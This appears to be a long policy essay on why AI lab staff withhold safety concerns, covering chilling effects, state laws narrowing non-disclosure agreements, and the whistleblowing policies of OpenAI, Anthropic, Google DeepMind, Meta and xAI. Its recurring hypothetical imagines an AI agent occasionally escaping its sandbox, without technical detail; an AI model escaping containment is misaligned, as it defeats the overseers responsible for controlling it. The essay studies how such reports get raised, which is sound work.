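Researchers have rarely tried to change implicit voice theories. Glassenberg tried to shift them briefly by making people angry or afraid, but the beliefs hardly changed. In a second experiment, he asked people how they would respond to invented situations. The beliefs did not predict their answers, but he concluded that the situations had measured willingness to help someone, so the result is weak evidence about whether the beliefs affect speaking up.

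Implicit theories about other subjects can change. Knoll and colleagues cite a study in which workshops on how learning alters the brain made participants more likely to believe that people can increase their intelligence. Beliefs about bosses may be harder to change because some bosses do punish criticism, so the beliefs aren't always mistaken.

In the most relevant experiment, reported in *How Leaders Inspire Voice*, Brykman and Maerz (2022) measured participants' beliefs without trying to change them, then put the participants into new teams, each with a leader who secretly worked for the researchers. According to Smith School of Business' *How Leaders Can Help Teams Find Their Voice*, 154 people in 42 teams invented products in three seven-minute sessions, while the leaders either accepted or rejected their ideas. Accepting ideas created a better climate for speaking up, and participants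 in that climate said they were more willing to speak. The climate made the most difference in teams whose members had most strongly believed beforehand that speaking up is risky.

This is encouraging because it suggests that leaders can influence even wary people. However, Brykman and Maerz measured what people intended to do, and the ideas were product suggestions, which are easier to offer than a warning. They also doubt that the experience changed people's beliefs. Someone can learn that this leader welcomes ideas and still expect the next one to resent them. *Silence in Organizations* (Knoll, 2021) lists how to address silence that people have not consciously chosen as an open question, and an experiment on intentions does not answer it.

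### An open door and an ambiguous log

None of these studies surveyed AI lab staff, so what follows is inference. Leaders who want to hear about problems often say that their door is always open, but an employee can fully believe them and still hold all five beliefs. She may accept that her manager wants to hear about problems and still expect him to be hurt if she points out one in his own design. If the invitation comes from the chief executive, accepting it means going over her manager's head, which she will be reluctant to do if she holds the third belief.

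Knoll and colleagues write that such beliefs "do not change by proclamation", and that people need to see repeated, visible actions that contradict them. *What You Still Can't Say at Work*, an MIT Sloan Management Review column by a researcher with 25 years in the field, describes how even people who feel fairly safe avoid remarks that challenge the organisation's purpose, its pay or its leaders' mistakes. One of the column's examples is "I think we're growing and making enough money right now". Similarly, AI lab staff who freely report software faults may never say that the company is releasing models too quickly.

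The belief that one needs solid data before speaking up is probably the most harmful of the five at a lab, because early signs of model misbehaviour are often rare and hard to repeat. Suppose the agent in the engineer's log leaves its sandbox in one of every 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* further runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, so she would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of a second example. At forty minutes each, those runs would take 2,000 hours of computing. She would probably need her manager's permission to use that much, so she would have to raise the concern to collect the evidence she thinks she needs before raising it.

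Research training may strengthen the belief that people need solid data before they speak up, since scientists learn not to announce a result they cannot support. Confidence may not weaken this belief. Starbuck expected it to affect employees less if they trusted their own creativity, but in the supervisors' ratings it seemed to affect them more. But some research teams enjoy sharing strange outputs from their models, and in such a team nobody would have to defend bringing up a single odd log.

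Labs need some standard of evidence, since staff already read only a tiny share of the transcripts that monitors flag and could not also investigate every hunch. But delaying a release requires much more evidence than asking a colleague to look at a log. An employee who believes she must have solid data before she speaks will apply the higher standard to both, so the people who could have run the other 3,000 tests will not know there is anything to look for.

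## Do speech restrictions silence more than they forbid?

Speech restrictions can silence more than they forbid, because people who are unsure what a rule covers tend to withhold even speech it permits, for fear of being punished. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. Unlike implicit voice theories, which people mostly bring to work with them, a chilling effect starts with a rule that leaders wrote and could change. The best evidence comes from three US states that limited what employers could put in non-disclosure agreements, and none of it comes from AI labs.

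### The theory of the chilling effect

The idea comes from American free speech law. The US Supreme Court used it during the Cold War to strike down anti-communist laws and applied it to libel in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Alabama's libel law made critics of public officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim, with almost no limit on the damages if they were wrong. Justice William Brennan reasoned that critics would then hold back even true statements, because they might doubt they could prove them in court or fear the expense of trying.

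*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) turned this reasoning into a general theory that most legal scholars still rely on, according to *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022). A rule that stops people from doing what it forbids is working as intended, and Schauer called this deterrence benign. A chilling effect occurs when the rule also stops people from doing what it allows.

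In Schauer's account, speech restrictions silence more than they forbid because the law is uncertain and mistakes are expensive. Someone who is sure that her speech is lawful still risks a court wrongly deciding otherwise. If it does, she pays a fine or damages, and even if she wins she has paid for a defence. She loses much less by staying silent, so a rational person says less than the rule allows. The term "chilling effect" has since spread beyond the courts, and American nuclear regulators use it for workplaces where staff are afraid to raise safety concerns.

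An employer's rule can have the same effect, with dismissal as the penalty instead of a fine. Suppose the engineer's lab tells staff not to share "sensitive information about model behaviour" with anyone who does not need it. She wants to send her log to her manager and the two colleagues who built the sandbox. The lab's lawyers would say the rule allows this, but she doesn't know that. She thinks there is a three-in-ten chance that somebody will decide her message broke the rule and, if so, a one-in-ten chance that the lab will punish her. By her estimate, sending the log adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the chance of a penalty.

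Before the rule, that chance (*p*) was 0.02, and the report was worth making because its benefit of 10 exceeded her expected loss of 6. Now *p* is 0.05 and her expected loss is 0.05 × 200 + 2 = 12, which exceeds the benefit. She keeps the log to herself, and the lab never gets a report that its rule permitted. The numbers are again invented, but in this example the rule changes her decision even though punishment remains unlikely.

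### Vague rules, broad rules and enforcement

A vague rule leaves people unsure what it covers, while a broad rule covers too much, sometimes in clear words. *Chill* (2026), an article in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that American courts treat these as separate defects in a law, although the constitutional doctrines apply to governments and not to private employers. The film producer Harvey Weinstein's company had a broad rule in its employment contract, which barred staff from disclosing non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company and its executives. An employee who had seen an executive harass someone could tell that the contract barred them from disclosing it.

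A vague rule and a plain ban need different remedies. If the engineer's lab plainly banned staff from sending logs to anyone, she would be certain that her message broke the rule, and *p* would rise to 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. Explaining the ban more clearly would not help, because she already understands it, so the lab would have to narrow it. With the vague rule, the lab could bring *p* back to 0.02 by adding one sentence saying that staff may always send logs to their manager and to the people who maintain the system.

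Vague rules also make selective enforcement easier, a problem that *Chill* describes in criminal law. A manager might overlook a forwarded log that makes the new model look good, then cite the rule against an employee whose log could delay the launch. Staff would reasonably conclude that the lab punishes people for bringing bad news, whatever its policy says. If the engineer thinks the lab punishes three in ten rule-breakers who bring bad news, the vague rule adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to *p*, and the cost of speaking rises to 24.

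When staff see a colleague punished, they all come to see speaking up as riskier. The rule can also seem broader than it is, because they rarely know exactly what the colleague did. Someone who heard about the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI, but not the details, could not tell which conduct to avoid and might avoid anything that could have led to them.

Non-disclosure agreements can silence people even when employers punish no one. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes a lawyer who advises companies to have all new employees sign one. If an employee later posts a bad review online, a strong letter about the agreement may be enough to get it removed. The paper also describes a Black woman who talked on a podcast about racism at a technology company where she had interned. Almost as soon as the episode appeared, she remembered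 that she had signed an agreement and asked the host to take the episode down. No court had ruled against her, and nothing suggests that the company had complained.

This kind of fear can last for years. People bound by secret settlements of harassment and assault claims described fear of enforcement, isolation and difficulty finding work, according to a policy brief from the Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026). Threats are more effective when people have a lot to lose, as with the exit agreements that put departing OpenAI employees' shares at risk.

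### Fear of punishment and fear of standing out

Penney thinks Schauer's theory is too narrow, because it treats a chilled person as someone who weighs a legal risk and decides to say nothing. He argues that people who are unsure what a situation requires look for a social norm and follow it. A chilling effect therefore changes what people say as well as how much they say. The engineer might notice that colleagues always describe strange behaviour by a model as a "configuration issue" and use the same phrase in her log, so the lab would receive an inaccurate report.

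The two theories suggest different remedies. If the engineer fears a penalty, a clearer rule or a credible promise not to punish her should help. If she is copying her colleagues, she needs to see some of them send blunt reports and come to no harm. Both motives could easily be present, and Morrison and Milliken's account of a climate of silence includes both.

Neither theory has much direct evidence, partly because withheld speech leaves no record. Penney quotes one review that calls studies of chilling effects "scarce and scattered" and another that calls their empirical basis "flimsy". Judges have the same difficulty. In *Laird v. Tatum*, protesters complained that army surveillance had chilled their speech, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case because a "subjective" chill was not enough. Yet in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, the Court struck down a California rule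 requiring charities to give the state their large donors' names, although the state kept the names secret. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority had not required proof that the rule deterred anyone.

Silence leaves no record, so some researchers have studied what people read online instead. Penney reported that traffic to Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics fell after the 2013 disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He also cites a study that treated increased use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that collects less data than Google, as a sign of wariness about surveillance. But news coverage of the disclosures may also have introduced people to DuckDuckGo, and deciding not to look something up is very different from deciding not to warn a manager.

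### Three states narrow their non-disclosure agreements

Most American workers have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Sockin and colleagues cite a study of 33,000 workers and 1,800 companies in which 57% of workers had one and 88% of companies used them for at least some staff. Many of these agreements cover more than trade secrets, and some contain non-disparagement clauses, so the researchers studied both kinds of restriction together.

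Between January 2019 and January 2020, California, New Jersey and Illinois barred employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct. California's law, the broadest, covered every unlawful act in the workplace, named non-disparagement agreements, and applied to contracts employees had already signed. Illinois's law applied only to new contracts that employers imposed without bargaining, and New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Employers in all three states could still protect trade secrets.

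Sockin and colleagues examined what workers then wrote on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers anonymously. They combined three comparisons of the reviews: before and after each law, between industries where the agreements were more and less common, and between states with and without such a law. A before-and-after comparison alone would have been misleading, because the #MeToo movement had drawn attention to harassment and the same states had passed other measures against it. If the agreements had been silencing people, criticism should have grown most in industries such as professional services, where 70% of workers had signed one, and least in industries such as construction, where 41% had.

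That is what they found in about 3.65 million reviews from 2015 to 2021. The estimated effect was a drop of 0.27 stars if every worker in an industry had an agreement. In an average industry about 60% did, so the laws lowered the average rating by 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.16 stars, or 4.7%. The researchers published an updated version in 2026, and the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives its main results:

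| Measure | Change after the laws |
|---|---|
| Average rating of the employer | Down about 6% |
| Mentions of harassment | Up 24% |
| Length of the "cons" section | Up about 8% |
| Length of the "pros" section | No change |
| Advice to management | Up 6% |

Workers also hid less about themselves. Glassdoor reviewers can leave out their job title, and in the 2022 version the share of critical reviewers who did so fell by 23%. If the new critics had still feared retaliation, more of them would probably have left out their titles.

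### Speech that the contracts never banned

Some of this new criticism was speech that contracts had forbidden, which would show only that the contracts had worked. But the laws freed people to talk about unlawful conduct, and the extra criticism went much further. Ratings of senior management and career opportunities also fell, although poor leadership and a lack of promotions are usually legal. The laws seem to have had the reverse of a chilling effect, with workers treating them as permission to say more than they protected.

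Complaints to government agencies are a better test, because federal law already protected people who made them. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal agency for workplace discrimination rose by 26% in the three states relative to the others. The increase was 33% among men and 16% among women, but the figure for women was not statistically significant. Sockin and colleagues could not compare industries with these data. Workplace safety inspections that followed a complaint rose by an estimated 43%, but this was not statistically significant either, and the pandemic had given workers more reasons to complain.

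Of these measures, inspections are the closest to raising a safety concern at an AI lab. Cheng, Li and Yang found a clearer result in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*: inspections prompted by whistleblowers rose significantly at sites in states that restricted the agreements. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that the agreements had been stopping some people from making reports they had a right to make.

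Few workers are likely to have read the new laws. News articles about non-disclosure agreements peaked in the year before the laws took effect. When Sockin and colleagues accounted for this coverage, the estimated effect on ratings shrank by a fifth and the effect on hidden job titles by about a quarter. The Weinstein scandal, more than a year before the laws, had a similar but temporary effect on reviews. A lab that quietly deletes a clause from its contracts may therefore encourage less speech than one that tells all current and former employees the clause is gone.

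### How far to trust these results

All three laws also banned retaliation against people who used their new freedom, so the study cannot separate the effect of this protection from that of narrower contracts. In December 2018, just before California's law took effect, a change to Glassdoor's form led fewer reviewers to hide their job titles. The change affected both industries with many agreements and those with few, in every group of states, so it probably does not explain the result.

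It seems unlikely that reviews became harsher because workplaces got worse. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited the agreements, and that companies filled vacancies faster. Employers may have fixed problems once they could no longer hide them. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found that the affected companies received more press coverage and that it became more negative, especially for large companies that already attracted media attention. These studies agree, but they are not independent tests because they draw on much the same state laws in the same few years.

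The greater difficulty in applying this evidence to AI labs is that most of the speech was addressed to strangers. Glassdoor reviewers warn job seekers, often after leaving the company, while the engineer wants to tell her manager about a log. The rise in advice to management is the only result in the table that resembles speaking up inside a company, and it was small. Contracts that restrict outside speech may also have less effect on internal speech, unless they are so vague that staff can't tell whether internal speech is covered.

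### When an employer punishes what staff post online

A rule can also affect people who don't intend to break it. *Employee “Free” Speech vs. Organizational Censorship on Social Media* (Solomon, Scott and Hall, 2025) examined how American employees react when their company acts against colleagues who post prejudiced statements on their own accounts. The study measured psychological safety, which earlier research found to be the main predictor of silence.

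In a survey of 704 full-time employees, Democrats felt safer at companies they expected to censor prejudiced posts, by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale, while Republicans felt less safe by 0.26. Employees' choices about where to work could have explained this difference, so the researchers ran an experiment. They asked another 704 employees to imagine that a colleague had posted something prejudiced, and told half that the company had censored the colleague and the other half that it had done nothing. Censorship raised Democrats' expected safety by 0.65 points and lowered Republicans' by 0.60. Across everyone, the correlation between censorship and safety was only 0.02, so a company that looked only at the average would have concluded that its policy made no difference.

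A third study varied the details. Each of 1,570 participants judged three invented cases, and Democrats felt safer with censorship in every version. Republicans' reactions depended on what the company punished:

- When the post merely criticised a group, censorship lowered Republicans' safety by 0.87 points. When the post was insulting or threatening, the researchers found no significant drop.
- When the colleague's account did not mention the company, safety fell by 0.39 points. When it did, there was again no significant drop.
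- Censorship of posts against transgender people lowered their safety by 0.81 points, but censorship of posts against Black people raised it by 0.27.

Republicans also showed no significant drop when the company had said beforehand that it was committed to preventing prejudice. The pattern suggests that people tolerate a limit better when it is narrow, concerns their employer and fits what the company has already said, although a non-significant result does not rule out an effect.

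Participants reacted almost identically whether the company fired the colleague or only made the colleague delete the post, with a difference of 0.08 points that was not statistically significant. This fits Schauer's theory poorly, because if people were mainly weighing a possible penalty, dismissal should have frightened them much more. They may instead have treated any punishment as a sign of whose views the company welcomed, which is closer to Penney's account. This evidence is weak, however, because nobody in the experiment faced a real penalty.

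The participants also reported how safe they would feel, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone spoke up. Prejudiced posts are also very different from warnings about a model. But AI lab staff disagree strongly too, for example about whether public criticism of their employer is a duty or a betrayal. If a lab punished a researcher for a critical post, some colleagues might feel relieved and others might stop raising concerns at work. An average score from a staff survey could hide both reactions.

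### Limits that help people speak

People can also fall silent because an organisation has too few rules. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, points out that people who are threatened or stalked speak less and speak differently, as do people who fear government punishment. Limiting one person's speech can therefore make another person freer to speak. In a lab's incident review, the evaluator who left a network setting open may be more likely to admit it if everyone in the room has agreed not to repeat names outside, and the lab would then learn whether the agent found the connection by accident.

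Clear limits can also protect the speaker. Suppose the engineer's lab has a policy that forbids staff to share the technical steps of an escape outside the security team but explicitly allows anyone to report that an escape occurred. She would then know what to leave out, and could point to the policy if her manager accused her of spreading sensitive information. This might lower *p* from 0.02 to 0.01 and the burden of speaking from 6 to 4, making her more willing to report than if the lab had no rule.

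The state laws that led to more criticism from workers removed only the part of their contracts that hid wrongdoing. The rest of the contracts remained in force, and trade secrets stayed protected. The research gives little support to the view that every restriction does harm, or that abolishing confidentiality would bring out more warnings.

### Bans on a single subject

Two technology companies, Coinbase in 2020 and Basecamp in 2021, restricted political discussion at work. A ban on one subject might be safer than a general limit, because staff know what to avoid. The studies of non-disclosure laws and social media posts cannot show how such a ban affects reports of ordinary work problems, because the laws concerned contracts that hid misconduct and the experiments concerned posts that employees made outside work.

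The theory suggests that the answer depends on how close the banned subject is to the company's business. At a company that makes accounting software, few people would mistake a fault report for a political opinion. At an AI lab the two overlap, because military contracts, regulation and the pace of development are both political subjects and questions about the lab's work. If legislators were debating a bill on AI agents that escape their sandboxes, the engineer might wonder whether her log now counted as political. A colleague who thought the company should delay the release until the bill passed would have more reason to wonder whether saying so was political.

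A lab that wanted such a ban could reduce this risk by stating that the ban never applies to concerns about the lab's own models, and by giving examples of what it forbids and what it allows. The lab could also test the effect by introducing the ban in some offices a few months before others. It could survey staff anonymously, before and after the ban, about what they had decided not to raise. This would come closer than counting reports to measuring how much permitted speech the ban deterred.

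## What do AI labs' own rules let staff say, and to whom?

Most leading AI labs let staff take safety concerns to managers, compliance teams and government authorities, but restrict what they may tell journalists or the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that set out these rules. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published much less, so outsiders can't check most of what those companies promise their staff.

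### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who refused could lose the equity they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign although his stake was worth nearly $2 million. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, says this was 85% of his family's net worth.

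The engineer might be penalised if she speaks, whereas a departing OpenAI employee risked losing money just for declining to promise silence, even if they had nothing critical to say. Many people in that position would sign, because they know what their equity is worth but can only guess how much they will one day want to criticise the company. According to an online post cited by AIWI, more than 500 former employees were under such agreements, and only five of them had publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI may have released others who saw no reason to announce it.

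OpenAI backed down that May, after the news site Vox reported on the agreements. Whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate, according to The Information. The SEC forbids companies to use contracts to stop people from reporting to it. OpenAI now says that it has non-disparagement agreements only with particular people whom it has also promised not to disparage. It said this in a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety.

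Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements too. It renounced them in July 2024 and promised not to enforce the old ones against people who raise safety concerns. Meta still enforces such a clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. At Meta's request, an emergency arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

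Dropping a non-disparagement clause reduces fear, mostly among people who have already left, but it doesn't make managers more likely to act on a concern. Enforcing one can also frighten people who never signed it. For example, a Meta engineer who reads about the fines might be unsure whether a warning about a model would count as disparagement. The Future of Life Institute concludes that Meta's enforcement undermines an otherwise reasonable reporting policy.

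### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
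2. Current and former staff should have an anonymous way to raise risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies should support open criticism and let staff discuss risks publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The first and fourth principles would reduce fear by removing penalties. The second would also address the belief that speaking up is futile, because a board or regulator can act on a report that a manager has ignored. The third comes closest to addressing unspoken beliefs, since staff who regularly hear colleagues criticise the company have less reason to assume that criticism is improper. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept because it would let each employee judge when the other routes had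 failed, and a mistaken judgement could make dangerous technical details public.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the company also pointed to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members. Both belonged to OpenAI, so neither was the independent organisation the signers had asked for.

The letter contained few details about what had gone wrong. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggests that the confidentiality agreements might explain why the accusations were so vague. But people with little to report would also have written a vague letter, and outsiders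 could not tell which explanation was right.

### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns, a three-page document, in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. An engineer who left OpenAI's California office and later realised that an old log showed a safety problem would therefore have to rely on the law rather than the policy.

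The policy separates misconduct, which means breaking the law or company rules or creating a hazard in the workplace, from AI safety concerns. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, and the examples include unsafe behaviour by a model and weak monitoring. The engineer's log would easily qualify if she worked there. She would not have to prove anything, only to believe reasonably that the matter needed more attention. OpenAI would handle her report differently from a complaint about a person, however:

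| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where staff should start | With whomever they are most comfortable telling | In ordinary research, product and launch discussions |
| Who handles it | Usually the compliance, employee relations or security teams | The compliance team, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke a law or a policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
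| What OpenAI promises | An acknowledgement, normally within two business days, and an update within 30 days | A message when the review is over |
| When the board hears | The audit committee may hear of serious allegations | The safety and security committee may hear, if compliance escalates the concern |

OpenAI states that the review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. The reviewers may close the matter if they conclude that the right people have already made a business decision. This could make reporting seem futile. If the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the reviewers will close her report this way, its chance of changing the outcome (*q*) falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The report is then worth 5 to her, less than the 6 she expects to lose by making it, so she stays silent. If she could show that somebody had deliberately broken a safety policy, her report would count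 as misconduct and the deadlines would apply, but a strange log seldom comes with evidence of intent.

OpenAI has some reason for this arrangement. Investigators can establish whether an employee forged a record, but experts may disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe, and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule them. Still, the policy does not let a dissatisfied employee take her concern directly to the board's safety committee. If it did, employees would have less reason to think that raising concerns is futile.

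OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line, opened in April 2024, mainly addresses fear. Staff can call or write at any hour, the compliance team can reply without learning who they are, and OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify them. But the content of a report can still identify its writer. If the engineer is the only person who has opened the log, her manager will know who reported it. According to a press account collected by AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that searched internal messages and documents to find who had access to leaked information. That tool was for press leaks, not hotline reports, but a frightened employee might not trust the company to keep the two separate.

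OpenAI bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone who raised a concern. The ban does not cover "honest feedback or performance management". Any company needs such an exclusion, or a single report would shield an employee from criticism of her work. But retaliation often looks like a poor appraisal. After investigating certain complaints, including ones about retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may contact the employee 30 to 45 days later to ask about further retaliation. A missed promotion could easily come after that. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least twelve months of monitoring and gave all nine companies in its index zero on this point.

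The policy also contradicts the unspoken belief that people need solid data before they speak up. Managers must listen and pass concerns on, and should make it safe to speak up when staff are unsure. But OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to pause and consider whether it followed sound reasoning and real debate. The advice is sensible, but someone already inclined to wait for more evidence could take it as a reason to keep waiting. Staff will probably learn more from how their manager responds to the next awkward question than from either passage.

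### Trade secrets and the press

OpenAI's staff may report to any government authority empowered to receive the report, including the US Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first. They may not reveal trade secrets to anyone else. In its January 2026 statement on the policy, OpenAI applies this ban to current and former employees, except where they have a legal right to make protected disclosures, and cites the technology's importance for US national security as the reason.

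A trade secret can be hard to recognise. The engineer may know that the model's code is a trade secret, but not whether the fact that an agent left its sandbox is one too. If she asks the legal department, she reveals that she is thinking of telling someone. OpenAI could reduce this chilling effect by giving examples of safety facts that staff may share, as it does for concerns they may raise.

The policy also lists leaking to the media and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct, and OpenAI asks staff to report colleagues' misconduct. A colleague could therefore report an engineer for discussing her log in a private group chat through the same hotline she used to raise her warning. Staff have to trust the compliance team both to protect people who warn and to help discipline people who leak, even when one person has done both.

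OpenAI reported broader protection for disclosures to outsiders in a survey than its policy provides. The Future of Life Institute asked whether companies protect disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer for broad protection but mentioned only government agencies in its accompanying note. An employee who relied on the survey answer and called a reporter could commit misconduct under the policy, except in the limited cases where European law protects public disclosure.

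### Anthropic's route for breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, while a separate internal policy covers lawbreaking and other misconduct. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the first version let staff report anonymously through software from an outside company, NAVEX. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they were about that officer.

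An officer who runs the framework understands what a breach means and can act on it, so staff have less reason to think reporting is futile. But an employee may be reporting that officer's own decision, and the alternative recipient is another senior executive. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a zero on whether it has a separate channel for concerns about senior executives, and full marks on anonymous two-way reporting.

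In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach the framework. This is probably the provision in these policies best suited to staff's unspoken beliefs about speaking up. The engineer could ask "would this count?" without accusing anyone, having solid data or obviously going over her manager's head. Her question would also give someone else a reason to look at her log. Anthropic hasn't published how often staff use this route or what happens when they do, so its value is still a reasonable guess.

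If staff can report only breaches of a lab's framework, their reports can cover only the commitments in it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if a model comes close to a danger threshold. Once a lab removes such a pledge, staff who think it should pause can still raise the danger itself, but they can no longer make the simpler argument that the company has broken its word.

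Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists other routes for these concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. In the 2026 survey, Anthropic said that its whistleblowing rules cover credible safety concerns even if nobody has broken a policy, and that its agreements contain no confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns.

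### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct, which lists places to take a concern and forbids retaliation, and on internal policies that outsiders can't read. According to its last detailed survey answers, which the Future of Life Institute collected in late 2025, staff can report credible safety concerns to a board member, an outside third party or a regulator, and may take a concern outside the company if Google misses its own deadlines. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. But many of DeepMind's London staff have signed the non-disparagement clause described earlier, so they have to reconcile internal rules that encourage reporting with a contract that forbids criticism.

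Meta summarises its internal whistleblower policy in its public code of conduct. In 2026 it was writing a separate procedure for AI. This will let staff anonymously report breaches of Meta's safety framework, or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Reports will go to the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, among others. These people can delay a release, so a report to them might well have an effect. But they may also have approved the release, which gives staff a reason to be afraid to come forward.

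xAI has published no policy. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees. That explains why outsiders don't need the policy in order to report something, but not why they shouldn't see it. In its late 2025 answers, xAI listed lawbreaking as the only subject that its policy explicitly covers. An xAI engineer with a puzzling log would therefore have to decide whether the agent's escape was illegal, which few engineers could do. The company has said elsewhere that its staff may warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

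The Future of Life Institute mentions Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are open about their internal reporting systems and publish statistics every year. Microsoft is not one of the nine companies in the index. Because it is so large, its totals reveal little about AI unless it counts AI-related reports separately, but they show that a technology company can publish such numbers.

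### The five labs compared

The latest edition of the index appeared in July 2026 and uses evidence up to 3 June. In response to that edition's survey, Google DeepMind said its whistleblowing rules had not changed, and xAI did not take part, so some of their entries date from late 2025. The last column covers regular figures on how many reports staff make and their outcomes.

| Lab | Policy public? | AI risk covered? | Anonymous reports? | Outside recipient? | Statistics? |
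|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes (January 2026) | Yes, as a separate category (January 2026) | Yes, with replies (January 2026) | Government authorities (January 2026) | None (July 2026) |
| Anthropic | For framework breaches only (March 2026) | Yes (July 2026) | Yes, with replies (July 2026) | Regulators and AI safety bodies (July 2026) | None (July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's general code (July 2026) | Yes, by its own account (late 2025) | Yes (late 2025) | Regulators and an independent third party (late 2025) | None (July 2026) |
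| Meta | No, only a summary (July 2026) | Yes, with a separate procedure in preparation (July 2026) | Planned for the AI procedure (July 2026) | Hotline run by an outside provider (July 2026) | None (July 2026) |
| xAI | No (July 2026) | Lawbreaking only (late 2025) | Yes, with no stated technical protection (late 2025) | Regulators (late 2025) | None (July 2026) |

The institute also scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mainly from international whistleblowing standards. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the first three are too small to mean much. The scores rely partly on companies' own descriptions of policies that nobody outside has read, which is why Google scored slightly higher than OpenAI. A zero can mean only that the institute found no information.

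Some individual scores are hard to reconcile with the evidence. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes it. Google received zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it had claimed in late 2025 to meet that deadline. The scores are more useful for identifying gaps the labs share. In the governance section, which covers areas such as outcome statistics, secure records and independent certification, only Meta scored any points, for training its staff.

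That gap matters most for the belief that reporting is futile. Employees can read a ban on retaliation and decide how much to trust it, but they can't learn from a policy whether earlier reports led to anything. If a lab published that staff had raised 40 safety concerns in a year and that nine of those concerns had changed a test or a release, the engineer would have some basis for her estimate of *q*. A lab reluctant to publish these figures could share them with its staff.

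### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI started a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. It asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and, as a second level of openness, to also publish how staff use the system, including the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how often people suffer retaliation. The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, responded by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

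OpenAI had published its policy before the campaign began. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questions how much of the decision to publish was public relations, since it followed the row over exit agreements. When Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, four of the six companies AIWI was tracking still had not done so: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. By the July 2026 index, none of the four had published a full policy.

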